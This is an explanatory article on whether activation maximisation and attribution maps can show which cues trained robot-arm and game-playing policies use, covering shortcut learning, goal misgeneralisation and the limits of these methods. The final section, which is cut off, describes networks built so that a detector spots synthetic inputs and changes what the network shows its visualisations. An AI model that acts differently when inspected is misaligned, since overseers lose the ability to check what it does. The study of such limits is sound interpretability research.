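# Activation maximisation as evidence that learned control policies use the intended decision cues

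## The claim that a controller uses the cue its designers intended

Activation maximisation is a technique for studying a trained neural network by searching for the input that most strongly activates one chosen part of it. People interpret that input as a picture of what the part detects. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers. Researchers have since applied the technique to networks that choose actions, including controllers for simulated robot arms, hoping to learn whether a controller uses the features of the scene that its designers intended.

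In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained several simulated robot arms to reach a red ball, each with a camera image as a source of information. An arm received a reward of 1 when its gripper came within ten centimetres of the ball's centre, and nothing otherwise. Some of the arms reached the ball at all 80 test positions. If nothing else in view is red, a network that goes to anything red would earn the same score, and if the ball is also the brightest patch in the image, so would a network that goes to the brightest patch. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that an arm has learned to go to the ball specifically. More tests in the same scene can't distinguish between these rules, but adding a red cube can. The cube cut the average success rate of one version of the arm from 100 to 24 per cent.

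The arm learns by reinforcement learning, which Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe as a loop. At each time step the learner receives an observation, takes an action and gets back a number, the reward. Here the observation is an image of 64 by 64 pixels, in some versions together with proprioception (the robot's readings of its own joint positions, angles and velocities). The policy is the function that maps observations to actions, in this case a neural network. Training adjusts the network so that the reward it collects becomes as large as possible on average. Later rewards count for less, so the quantity that training tries to maximise is the expected value of

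r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Only rewards appear in this sum. Two policies that take the same actions in every training situation collect the same total, whatever it was in the image that moved them, and the sum gives no ground for preferring one to the other.

In continuous control, actions are real-valued quantities such as a joint velocity or a torque. Dai and colleagues simplified this slightly by letting the network choose among five settings for each direction of movement. In both cases, an output means something like "a few centimetres to the left". A controller has no output that means "ball", unlike an image classifier, whose outputs are labelled with the names of objects.

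Many training methods give the network an additional output, the value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come from the present situation. It helps with training but does not choose the action, and it may rely on different cues from the policy. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that the policy and value function of a single game-playing network had learned different proxies for the goal. An image that strongly activates the value function is therefore weak evidence about which cues the policy uses to control the arm.

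### Cues, shortcuts and reliance

A cue is a property of the observation that could guide an action, such as the position of the ball or the colour of a patch. The intended cue is the one the designers want the action to depend on, and they have to specify it before the test. A shortcut is an unintended cue that correlates with the right action in training but may not do so in use. If a robot arm will only ever encounter one red object, its designers may be content for it to rely on redness alone, in which case redness is the intended cue.

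*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a small network trained to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. Sorting by shape, location or number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) would work on these pictures and on new ones made the same way. The network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. The paper also describes rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint. The experimenters had assumed that an animal that succeeds at a human task does it the way a human would, and people make the same assumption about neural networks.

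Policies can also take shortcuts. In the video game Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The built-in opponent follows the ball's height, so its paddle is nearly always level with the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reported that trained agents can use the position of the opponent's paddle to place their own. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) reported that such an agent can reach the maximum score and choose the correct action in an ordinary frame. Removing the opponent, or keeping it still while the ball approaches, doesn't make the game harder for a human, but the paper found that either change makes the agent play worse.

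Langosco and colleagues deliberately created such a gap in the game CoinRun. During training, they always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they later put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and still ran competently to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced this failure, because always moving right no longer earned the full reward.

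Training the same network on the same task does not always produce an agent that uses the same cue. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. They then offered each agent a green line and a yellow gem. Most of the agents still moved through the maze efficiently, but many preferred the line and others the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the split to the image's colour channels. Yellow on a screen is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. In a further batch of 512 agents, one had a strong preference that none of the others shared.

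*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the same pattern across machine learning. If a training procedure is sensitive only to performance on data like the training data, it produces an arbitrary one of the many models that perform well on such data. What an activation maximisation picture reveals about one trained network may therefore not hold for another network trained the same way.

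A policy relies on a cue if changing that cue alone, in situations that arise in use, changes what the policy does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* presents causal claims in general in a similar way, as claims about what would happen if something were changed. For example, a change in air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings a storm, so the two occur together, but turning the needle by hand does not affect the weather. A training score likewise covers only cases in which the ball, the redness and the brightness occurred together, and a higher score adds more cases of the same sort. High reward therefore cannot establish that the policy relies on the ball.

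The word "alone" in the definition requires what the encyclopedia calls a "surgical" change, one that can affect the outcome only through the factor in question. Deleting the ball from the image also removes a red patch and a bright patch, so if the arm then fails, this shows only that it uses something about that part of the scene. Repainting the ball blue is closer to a surgical change. The words "in use" also matter, because a network may react to a contrived image in ways that never appear in the scenes it will actually face.

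### Responding to a cue, needing it and using nothing else

In its weakest sense, "the policy uses the ball" can mean that the policy responds to the ball, so that for at least some images, moving the ball while holding everything else fixed changes the action. This response amounts to reliance if the images are ones that the arm encounters in use, but it may not if they are synthetic. A policy can also respond to many other cues. A Pong agent that positions its paddle according to the opponent's paddle may well respond to the ball too, for instance to its horizontal distance, so evidence that it responds to the ball could be sound without revealing that it follows the opponent's paddle.

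The sentence can also mean that the policy needs the ball, so the arm fails at its task without it. A policy can respond to the ball without needing it, because another cue may carry the same information. Suppose the ball casts a shadow and the network uses both. Moving the ball shifts the arm, but the shadow might be enough when the ball is hidden. Testing for need by removing something from the image can also mislead, since the policy may fail merely because the network was never given an image without it. Dai and colleagues raise this worry about a test in which they made the robot invisible.

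On the strongest reading, the policy uses the ball and nothing else. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, who study shortcuts in general-purpose robot policies, write the condition as

P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

where a is the action, u the feature that ought to matter (say, the shape and pose of the object to pick up) and v one that ought not to (the texture of the background). Given u, the value of v makes no difference to the action. The equation needs some care. Where u fixes v completely, as the position of the ball fixes the position of the only red patch, it holds for every policy, including one that goes by v, since v then adds no information to u. It has content only over scenes in which the two vary separately, and the training scenes may include none.

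Designers who want a controller to work in new surroundings usually mean this strongest reading, though "nothing else" still allows other legitimate inputs, such as the position of the arm. This reading is also the hardest to establish, because an experimenter can vary one v at a time, but the claim covers every v, including those nobody has thought of.

### What a picture would have to do

Activation maximisation alters an input step by step until a chosen output is as large as possible. The result, called the preferred input, need not resemble any scene the policy has encountered.

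Attribution scores how much each part of one observation contributed to one output. People usually view these scores as a heat map over the image, called an attribution map or saliency map.

*Feature Visualization* (2017), an influential guide to activation maximisation in image classifiers, claims that optimising an input separates the causes of a network's behaviour from things that merely correlate with them. If the method did the same for controllers, it would make the distinction needed in the red-ball case.

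Whether it holds depends on what counts as verification. In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher of statistics Mayo (2025) argues that data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have shown it to be false if it were. By this standard, a picture verifies that the arm's policy uses the ball only if the picture would probably have looked different had the policy used a shortcut.

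Suppose activation maximisation returns a red blob. A network that relies on brightness would more likely have produced a white one, so the picture counts against brightness. But a network that relies on redness would also have produced a red blob, so the picture does not help us tell whether the network uses the ball or just redness. Mayo discusses a similar mistake with swans. One white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, but it hardly supports the claim that 90 per cent of them are white, because many other percentages remain possible. Similarly, a picture that rules out one shortcut is weak evidence for the intended cue, because other shortcuts remain possible.

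Attribution maps must meet the same requirement, and in Pong they have failed to. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) point out that maps for trained agents highlight the ball and both paddles, so a viewer easily concludes that the agent takes account of everything relevant. One would expect roughly the same map from an agent that plays as intended. Blüml and colleagues argue that only altering the game can reveal the shortcut.

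A difference between pictures can expose a false claim only if the reader notices it and doesn't explain it away. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that saliency methods and studies of single neurons have relied too heavily on intuition, which researchers should instead use as a starting point for falsifiable hypotheses. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes up their point that heat maps and visualisations often serve as descriptive aids and make no testable claim. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, sets a testable standard: an explanation should predict behaviour in situations that preserve the supposed mechanism but break the competing shortcuts. By that standard, anyone who claims that an arm uses the ball as its cue would have to predict, before the test, that the arm will ignore a red cube.

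Researchers can also measure how often a picture would have looked different if the model had used a different cue. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) does this for classifiers by comparing a normal model with one that relies on a planted signal. To confirm which is which, it adds the signal to an input that lacks it and records the probability each model gives to the class associated with the signal. A model counts as normal if this probability stays below 0.1 for every class and every signal tested. If the two models' explanations look alike, the explanation method is unlikely to alert anyone to the faulty model. The same test for the arm would compare pictures made by the same procedure from two policies, one shown to use redness and one shown not to. If both policies produce the same red blob, the blob can't show whether either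 one uses redness, however much it looks like a ball.

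## How activation maximisation and attribution are computed for a policy

The procedure behind a picture such as the red blob leaves marks of its own on it. In its simplest form, activation maximisation keeps the trained network fixed and looks for

x* = argmax f(x)

where x is the input, f(x) is the activation of the chosen unit or output, and argmax picks out the x at which f is largest. Software can compute, for every pixel, how fast f would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. These rates together form the gradient, and the search repeatedly takes a small step along it:

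x ← x + η ∂f(x)/∂x

where η sets the size of the step. Training uses the same calculation but changes the network's weights and leaves the input alone.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the technique in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), applying it to small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12 patches of natural images. They started from random pixel values and stopped when the activation no longer rose by much. Since f can often grow without limit as pixel values grow, they rescaled the image x after every step to keep its length (the square root of the sum of its squared values) at the dataset average. A first-layer unit adds up weighted pixels, so the image that maximises it is just its pattern of weights. No formula gives that image for deeper units, and the search may end at a local maximum, where every small step lowers f although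 a higher point exists elsewhere.

The result depends on how the input is limited. For a toy controller with two inputs and the output 3x₁ − x₂, fixing the length of x at 1 gives a maximising input of about (0.95, −0.32), which shows that x₂ lowers the output. If each value must instead lie between 0 and 1, the maximising input is (1, 0), and x₂ appears to have no effect. Erhan and colleagues tried limiting each value to a range on digits and got worse pictures. However, a camera only produces values within a fixed range, so this kind of limit is closer to the conditions in which a controller is used.

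### The recipe for the robot arms

Dai and colleagues began with an image of random values between 0 and 1 and repeated the following steps 20 times:

1. Enlarge or shrink the image by a random amount.
2. Shift it by a random distance, which practitioners call jitter.
3. Apply a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings.
4. Compute the gradient of the target's mean activation, divide it by its own length, and add 0.1 times the result to the image.
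5. Raise any value below 0 to 0 and lower any value above 1 to 1.

The first three steps are regularisers, which steer the search away from unwanted solutions. Without them, according to *Feature Visualization*, the search mostly produces fine-grained noise that the network responds to strongly, much like the tiny alterations that fool image classifiers. This happens partly because many networks slide their filters across the image several pixels at a time, so some pixels affect the gradient more than their neighbours and a checkerboard appears. Dai and colleagues found that combining blurring with random scaling and shifting worked best of the options they tried, though some of the checkerboard remained.

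Blurring suppresses rapid alternation between neighbouring pixels, but it also suppresses real edges and fine texture. If an arm recognised the ball by a fine grain on its surface, the grain would probably be missing from the picture. In the pseudocode that Dai and colleagues published, the blurred image also replaces the previous one, so the effect accumulates. Detail added in the first step is blurred 19 more times, which is equivalent to a single blur more than four times as wide. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, avoid this accumulation by transforming a temporary copy at each step and leaving the original unchanged.

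Random scaling and shifting favour patterns that work at many sizes and positions over those that work only at one exact alignment with the pixel grid. This does little harm for a classifier, because a dog should get the same label anywhere in the photograph. But a policy controlling an arm has to move it left or right according to where the ball is, and might use the ball's apparent size to estimate distance. Large random shifts or changes in scale would therefore blur the information that guides the action.

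Dividing the gradient by its length makes every step equally long, however strongly the target responds. A unit that barely responds can therefore yield as vivid a picture as an important one, so readers need to know the activation each picture reached. The fixed step length also limits how far the search can go. If the published pseudocode matches the code that produced the pictures, 20 steps of 0.1 can move the image a total distance of about 2. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so a change spread evenly over the image comes to less than 0.02 per value, on a scale from 0 to 1. A change confined to a five-by-five patch comes to about 0.23 per value. Such a picture shows the direction in which the activation first rises and may be far from any maximum. For comparison, Zhu and Cangelosi ran 1,000 steps.

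They also had the search adjust the strengths of the wave patterns that add up to an image (its Fourier components) instead of its pixels, which they say reduces the noise. *Feature Visualization* explains more carefully that changing the coordinates alters the search's path and can alter which maximum it reaches, but doesn't move or remove any maxima, including the noisy ones.

Removing the finest waves altogether does restrict the search, and Bladon and Bent (2026) did this in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*. They studied a network that predicts how regions of the human brain respond to video, and searched for images that would most excite each region. When they allowed colour as well as grey, the activation for a face-selective region hardly changed (0.343 against 0.339), but a fine pink and teal texture spread over the face. The activation alone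 did not show that the search had begun to exploit such texture.

### Real images, and searches that stay close to them

Instead of synthesising an input, researchers can look through real observations. In *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) let a trained agent play its game and recorded where in each frame a chosen filter responded, and how strongly. They ranked the frames by the filter's single highest response, then cut out the image patch that could have influenced that response. In Seaquest, the team had suspected from watching one unit's activity during play that it responded to submarines, and the patches confirmed this.

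Real patches cannot contain adversarial noise created by the search, and they can also show what activates a unit moderately. However, features often occur together in real scenes, so it can be unclear which one activates the unit. The patches that activate a unit in the robot arm's policy most strongly may all show the ball, its shadow and the same stretch of table. The agent's behaviour also determines which observations are available. An arm that always reaches for the ball produces many frames with the gripper next to the ball and few of other arrangements.

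Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out a statistical problem as well. If one keeps every image above some threshold of activation, and high activations are rare, most of the images kept lie just above the threshold. Moving the threshold slightly can replace many of them and seem to change what the unit means. Regularised synthesis has the opposite fault, in their analysis: it returns a single extreme image that may be nothing like a typical image that activates the unit. Their own method draws images from the distribution

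q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

where p(x) is the probability of x among natural images, s(x) is the activation, and β sets how strongly to favour high activation. To approximate p they use a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image through many small steps of cleaning, and they push each step towards higher activation.

In a test on 100 features of an image model, Zhou and colleagues adjusted three methods to reach similar activations. Four people then rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of pictures conveyed a shared meaning. The new method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. MACO is a form of activation maximisation that fixes the strengths of the waves making up an image at values typical of natural images. DiffExplainer, from 2025, searches for a text prompt whose generated images activate the target. DEXTER, also from 2025, uses prompts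 too, and Zhou and colleagues argue that such methods lose whatever a prompt cannot describe. However, the ratings measure how readable the pictures are, and a generator can make a picture readable by adding objects that don't affect the network's response. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural images may hide unnatural patterns that do affect it.

For a robot in a simulator, p would have to describe the robot's camera images. Rupprecht and colleagues, for example, search with a learned generator of the environment's states. A generator trained only on the red-ball scenes would almost inevitably produce a ball whenever the target required red. The resulting images would then look like evidence that the policy used the intended cue, even if it relied on redness.

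Starting from a real image and taking only a few steps is another way to keep the result realistic. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, treat the network at each input as a matrix W(x) that turns the input into the output. To raise the output in direction u, they step the input along W(x)ᵀu. In a network whose units switch on or off, this is the ordinary gradient, so they soften the switches when computing the direction and leave the network's output unchanged. Ten such steps added beaks and long necks to photographs that contained no ostrich, whereas ten ordinary gradient steps added mostly noise. The softened direction is no longer the exact gradient, and their tests used image classifiers. For a policy, the same approach would show what to add to a camera frame to push the arm left, but the result would be specific to that frame.

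### Choosing what to maximise in a controller

In continuous control, the network often outputs a mean for each action, and training adds random variation around it. Maximising the mean of a steering output finds an image that makes the policy steer as far as possible in one direction. A second search, which maximises the negative of the output, is needed for the other direction because the policy might respond to different cues, such as steering right when it sees the target and left when it sees the edge of the road. Neither image shows what makes the policy steer straight, since that action lies in the middle of the range. A further search could look for an image that produces an output near zero, but a blank image might satisfy it.

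Of the five settings for each direction of movement, Dai and colleagues maximised the one for the largest positive movement. Their pictures therefore leave out the opposite movement and the choice to stay still. With outputs of this kind the experimenter can target the logit, the raw score z_i of setting i, or the probability that the network derives from all the scores:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

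The search can raise p_i by lowering the other settings' logits, without finding anything that favours setting i, so Zhu and Cangelosi prefer to maximise the logit. *Feature Visualization* also reports better images from logits, but suggests that this may be because probabilities are harder to optimise. But an image that raises one setting's logit may raise a neighbouring setting's even more, and at test time the arm takes the setting with the highest logit. Running the finished image through the policy and checking the action would reveal this.

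Other targets, such as the value estimate, are less directly related to the action. In one agent that Such and colleagues studied, the output they maximised was the probability of a low reward, so the picture showed a bad situation rather than a reason to choose an action. A hidden unit may give a simpler picture, but the picture doesn't show whether the unit affects the action. In Dai and colleagues' networks, the policy and the value estimate share hidden layers, so a unit could matter mainly for the value estimate.

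An output without a built-in limit will keep rising until the limit on the image stops it, perhaps far beyond any command the motors can carry out. Many controllers therefore pass the output through tanh, a function that squeezes any number u into the range from −1 to 1. The curve is almost flat at both ends, so ordinary gradient ascent nearly stops there. At u = 5.5, for example, the slope is about 0.00007. Normalising the gradient restores the step length, but above about u = 9 standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds tanh(u) to exactly 1 and the gradient to zero, which leaves nothing to normalise. Maximising u itself avoids this problem and gives the same best image, since tanh(u) always rises with u. Erhan and colleagues likewise maximised each unit's total input before the squashing function.

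A policy may also receive proprioception and carry a memory from one step to the next, so its output is f(x, p, h), where p stands for the joint readings and h for the memory. A search over images needs fixed values for both, and Dai and colleagues set them to zero. For another experiment in the same paper, which froze the memory, they recommended using its average value because zeros might take the network outside its normal operation. Zeros might have the same effect in the image search. Zero joint angles also describe a specific posture, which the arm may never adopt. Repeating the search with joint readings and memories recorded at several moments of a real episode would show how much the picture depends on them.

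Policies without memory often receive several frames at once so that they can detect motion. The Atari agents of Such and colleagues receive the last four. If the search can adjust each frame separately, it can produce a ball that jumps about in ways the game never allows. Using one image for every frame avoids this but rules out movement. Bladon and Bent used this method, repeating a single still 64 times. They still obtained streaks resembling a long-exposure photograph for a brain region that responds to motion, but they could not tell whether the model had learned to detect motion or only still images that suggest it. Images made this way for a policy that uses the ball's velocity would leave the same doubt.

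### Different starts, different pictures

The random starting image can also affect the result. Erhan and colleagues tried nine starts for each unit and mostly got the same pattern with nearly the same activation, which surprised them for units several layers deep. They suggested that if the results differ, one could average them, keep the one with the highest activation, or show them all.

When a search is run several times, the image with the highest activation may not be the best one to keep. Bladon and Bent ran five searches for each of seven brain regions. All five for the face-selective region produced facial features, but the clearest face did not have the highest activation. The top image for that region produced about four times the activation of a photograph of a face (0.339 against 0.080), so the search had gone well beyond what real faces provide. More activation can then come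 from details that don't make the picture more recognisable.

Bladon and Bent recommend choosing representative pictures by eye from several restarts, which is reasonable for illustration but risky for verification. They knew that the region they studied responds to faces, and in the published grid they replaced one of the five pictures with the clearest face their procedure had ever produced. Similarly, if someone expects a robot arm to look for a ball and picks the most ball-like of five pictures, their expectation has partly determined the result. Showing the picture and activation from every restart avoids this.

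Restarts may also all miss part of what a unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose simplest picture suggested the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. When the article produced several pictures at once, with an added reward for differing from one another, some lacked the eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mainly to the texture of fur. Such a reward can introduce irrelevant details, so the article checks the result against real images.

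### How attribution scores one observation

Attribution starts from a real observation, so the joint readings, memory and earlier frames are already set, but the experimenter still has to choose which output to explain. *Understanding RL Vision*, for example, computed attributions for both the value function and the policy of a CoinRun agent. Below, F(x) is the chosen output and S_n is the score of input n, such as one pixel.

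Gradient saliency, for which researchers usually cite *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), uses the gradient again, this time as the result:

S_n = ∂F(x)/∂x_n

A pixel's attribution score gives the effect of a very small change to that pixel, and such a change may not correspond to anything that can happen in the scene. Many maps show only the score's absolute value.

Grad-CAM works at the level of a convolutional layer, which slides a set of filters over the image and records each filter's response at every position. Let Aᵏ be the map of responses of filter k. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the output over the m × n positions of that map to get a weight, and adds up the weighted maps:

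ω_k = (1/mn) Σ ∂F(x)/∂Aᵏ

S = max(Σ_k ω_k Aᵏ, 0)

A Grad-CAM map has only as many positions as the layer it is computed from, so software has to enlarge it to fit the image. Grad-CAM also sets negative values to zero, which removes every region that lowers the output. If positive values mean steering right, a map of the steering output F therefore shows only the regions that push the steering to the right, and a map of −F is needed to show those that push it to the left.

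Integrated gradients compares x with a baseline input x′, which stands for the absence of information. The method moves in a straight line from x′ to x and adds up the gradient along the way:

S_n = (x_n − x′_n) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_n dα

The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the policy's output for the input x and its output for the baseline x′. A black image is a common baseline, but Dai and colleagues got better maps by using the average of many frames recorded during testing.

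Occlusion covers part of the image and measures how far the output moves. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, note that the traditional grey square adds information, because the network may take it for a grey object. They blur a small region around position (i, j) instead, and define the score as

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where I is the sequence of frames up to the present, I′ is the same sequence with the blur in the latest frame only, and π gives the logits of all the actions. A second map uses the value estimate in the same way. Since the earlier frames stay as they were, an agent with memory may already know what the blur hides. In Pong, their map gave almost no weight to an approaching ball, which they put down to the ball's predictable course.

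To occlude part of an image, Dai and colleagues covered a circle of five pixels' radius with the matching part of the average frame. They did this instead of blurring it because some of their robot arms responded to a blurred spot as if it were the target. The ball appears in a different place in each episode, so it should nearly vanish from the average frame and leave the table behind. They judged by eye that occlusion gave more interpretable maps than the other two methods they compared, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients.

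Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues proposed in 2015, starts with the value of the output and shares it out backwards, layer by layer. In its basic form, unit i receives

R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj) R_j

where a_i is the activation of unit i, w_ij is the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer, and R_j is the share that unit j has already received. Each unit thus passes its share back in proportion to what the units below contributed. The division becomes unstable where positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, so practical versions add a small constant to the denominator.

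### When the action is saturated

Suppose the toy controller now has a tanh at the end, so that its action is

a = tanh(3x₁ − x₂)

and the observation is x = (2, 0.5). The sum inside the brackets is 5.5, and the action is 0.99997, practically the hardest possible turn. The methods score the two inputs as follows. (Grad-CAM does not apply, since there is no convolutional layer.)

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
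|---|---|---|
| Gradient of a | 0.0002 | −0.00007 |
| Gradient before the tanh | 3 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1.09 | −0.09 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 1.09 | −0.09 |
| Occlusion, replacing with 0 | 1.46 | 0.00002 |
| Occlusion or integrated gradients, baseline (1, 0.5) | 0.013 | 0 |

The gradient of the action with respect to x₁ is nearly zero at this observation, yet setting x₁ to zero changes the action from 0.99997 to −0.46, which reverses the turn. Both results are correct. The curve is flat near this observation, so small changes in x₁ have no visible effect, but a large change moves the controller off the flat part.

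Software often rescales each map so that its highest score is 1, which hides how small these gradients are. The rescaled maps still disagree. The score for x₁ is three times that for x₂ under the gradient, twelve times under integrated gradients from zero, and about 69,000 times under occlusion with zeros. Occlusion gives x₂ a score near zero because the action stays saturated when x₂ is removed. Without rescaling, averaging gradient maps over an episode is misleading. The gradient for x₁ is 3 at an action of zero, about 15,000 times its value here, so the average would mostly reflect gentle corrections and contain almost nothing from hard turns. Taking the gradient before the tanh removes that imbalance, but it also gives weight to changes that would never reach the motors.

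In the last row of the table, replacing x₁ with 1 instead of 0 lowers its score from 1.46 to 0.013. The relevant score depends on the situations the controller will meet. If x₁ always lies between 1 and 3 while x₂ stays near 0.5, the action hardly varies and the policy barely relies on x₁. If x₁ can fall to zero, x₁ determines which way the controller turns. An average observation may also be an unrealistic baseline. If x₁ is 2 in half of all cases and −2 in the other half, its average is 0, which never occurs.

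## What can be inferred from the pictures in theory

An engineer who looks at a red blob and concludes that the arm relies on the ball is assuming four things:

1. The preferred input shows what drives the output at its maximum.
2. The same thing drives the output in the ordinary states that the policy meets in use.
3. The viewer names the cue correctly.
4. No other cue also drives the output.

The first three premises are enough to show that the arm responds to the ball, perhaps among other things, but all four are needed to show that it uses the ball and nothing else.

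### A case in which the inference works

For very simple policies the inference is sound. Let the action be

a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ is the strength of the intended cue in the observation and x₂ is the strength of a shortcut. Suppose the two were always equal in training. A policy with weights (1, 0) follows the intended cue, one with weights (0, 1) follows the shortcut, and one with weights (0.5, 0.5) averages them. Whenever x₁ = x₂, all three take the same action, so no test in the training scenes can tell them apart.

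Activation maximisation can show which cues a linear policy uses. Suppose the first input is the intended cue and the second is a shortcut that always accompanied it in training. Among inputs of length 1, a linear function is largest at the one that points in the same direction as its weights. The search therefore returns (1, 0) for a policy that uses only the intended cue, (0, 1) for one that uses only the shortcut, and (0.71, 0.71) for one that weights both equally. A linear policy also responds to each cue at the same rate everywhere, so what holds at the maximum holds in ordinary states too. *Feature Visualization* says that optimisation separates causes from mere correlates, and this is true here because the search can reach inputs that never occurred in training, such as (1, 0), which contains the intended cue without the shortcut.

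Even in the linear case, the result depends on how the experimenter limits the input. Let x₁ be the intended cue and x₂ the shortcut, each ranging from 0 to 1, and take the policies 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1 and 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9. Both reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1), so their pictures are identical. But the first policy mainly follows the intended cue, while the second mainly avoids the shortcut. When both cues are at full strength, the first outputs 0.9 and the second 0.1. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2023) uses a similar pair to prove that the extremes of a linear function need not identify it when its inputs are bounded. The paper adds that regularisation can help. For example, fixing the length of the input vector at 1, instead of bounding each cue, gives maxima at (0.99, −0.11) for the first policy and (0.11, −0.99) for the second.

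An accurate picture still describes only one network. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, and cues that always coincide are collinear. In the linear example, two training runs may produce the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) with equal reward. A ranking that is faithful to both networks must change between runs, and a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them. Leaving the two cues unranked avoids the conflict but makes the ranking incomplete. An engineer who retrains a controller therefore needs a new picture.

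### A maximum outside the ordinary states

Now let the policy be

a = x₂ + 10 · max(0, x₁ − 1)

and suppose that in real states both cues lie between 0 and 1. The second term is then always zero, and every real action follows the shortcut x₂. But the optimiser may use values from 0 to 2. The largest output it can reach is 12, at (2, 2), and 10 of those 12 come from the intended cue.

The search's result depends on where it starts. From (0.8, 0.5), raising x₁ slightly has no effect, so the search raises only the shortcut and ends at (0.8, 2) with an activation of 2. From (1.2, 0.5), the output rises ten times as fast with x₁ as with x₂. If the search stops after moving a distance of 0.5, as a search with few steps might, the first run ends at (0.8, 1.0) and the second at about (1.70, 0.55). The first picture shows a stronger shortcut and the second a stronger intended cue, although the policy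 is the same. Keeping the run with the highest activation, one option Erhan and colleagues suggested, selects the second picture, which is misleading.

The first run also shows that a picture can contain things that do not drive the output, even where the search stopped. The intended cue, at 0.8, is left over from the start. Experimenters can check for this by deleting each ingredient from the finished picture and running the policy again. Deleting the intended cue from the first picture leaves the activation unchanged, so the cue contributes nothing there. At the global maximum, deleting it cuts the activation from 12 to 2, so that picture passes the check but still gives the wrong explanation of every real action.

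The activation is a better sign of trouble. No real state produces an activation above 1, so a value of 12 shows that the search has reached inputs outside the range of real states, where the policy may behave differently. The high value doesn't prove that it does, since a linear policy also produces larger outputs from larger inputs.

Swapping the cues gives the policy

a = x₁ + 10 · max(0, x₂ − 1)

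which follows the intended cue in every real state. It too has its maximum of 12 at (2, 2) and its minimum of 0 at (0, 0). A reader who knew the exact maximum and minimum of both policies, and the outputs there, still could not say which policy uses the shortcut.

The main theorem of Geirhos and colleagues generalises this problem. It concerns a function f whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1, and it assumes a perfect visualisation, which shows the reader the inputs at which f is largest and smallest, together with both values. The reader may use any rule to predict f(x) for a new input x. Always guessing the midpoint between the two values gives an error of at most half the range. No rule can guarantee a smaller error for arbitrary functions, neural networks, functions made of linear pieces, or functions that only rise or only fall. For any rule and any function in one of these classes,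 the class contains another function with the same visualisation on which the rule is off by at least half the range for at least one input. A second theorem shows that the reader can't even be sure whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

The proof compares two functions along the path from the minimum to the maximum. One stays at the minimum until halfway and then climbs, while the other climbs immediately and reaches the maximum by halfway, so at the midpoint they differ by the full range. Both functions respond to the same cue, so it is the pair of policies with swapped cues, not this construction alone, that leads a reader to name the wrong cue.

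The theorem does not apply to constant functions or linear functions of a single input, because their extremes determine them completely. The same is true of some linear functions of several inputs. If the reader knows that the output can change only slowly with the input, the extremes may also reveal which extreme a new input is closer to. A typical neural controller fits none of these cases. But the theorem concerns the worst case, and a reader's guess about a particular network may well be right. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce, but they do not establish how often it does.

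### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos and colleagues also built networks whose pictures have nothing to do with their normal behaviour. They started with an image classifier that had one unit, F, for feathers and another, D, for doughnuts. They then trained a small detector E to output 1 for natural images and 0 for the synthetic images that arise during activation maximisation, and wired the three into a new unit:

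A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

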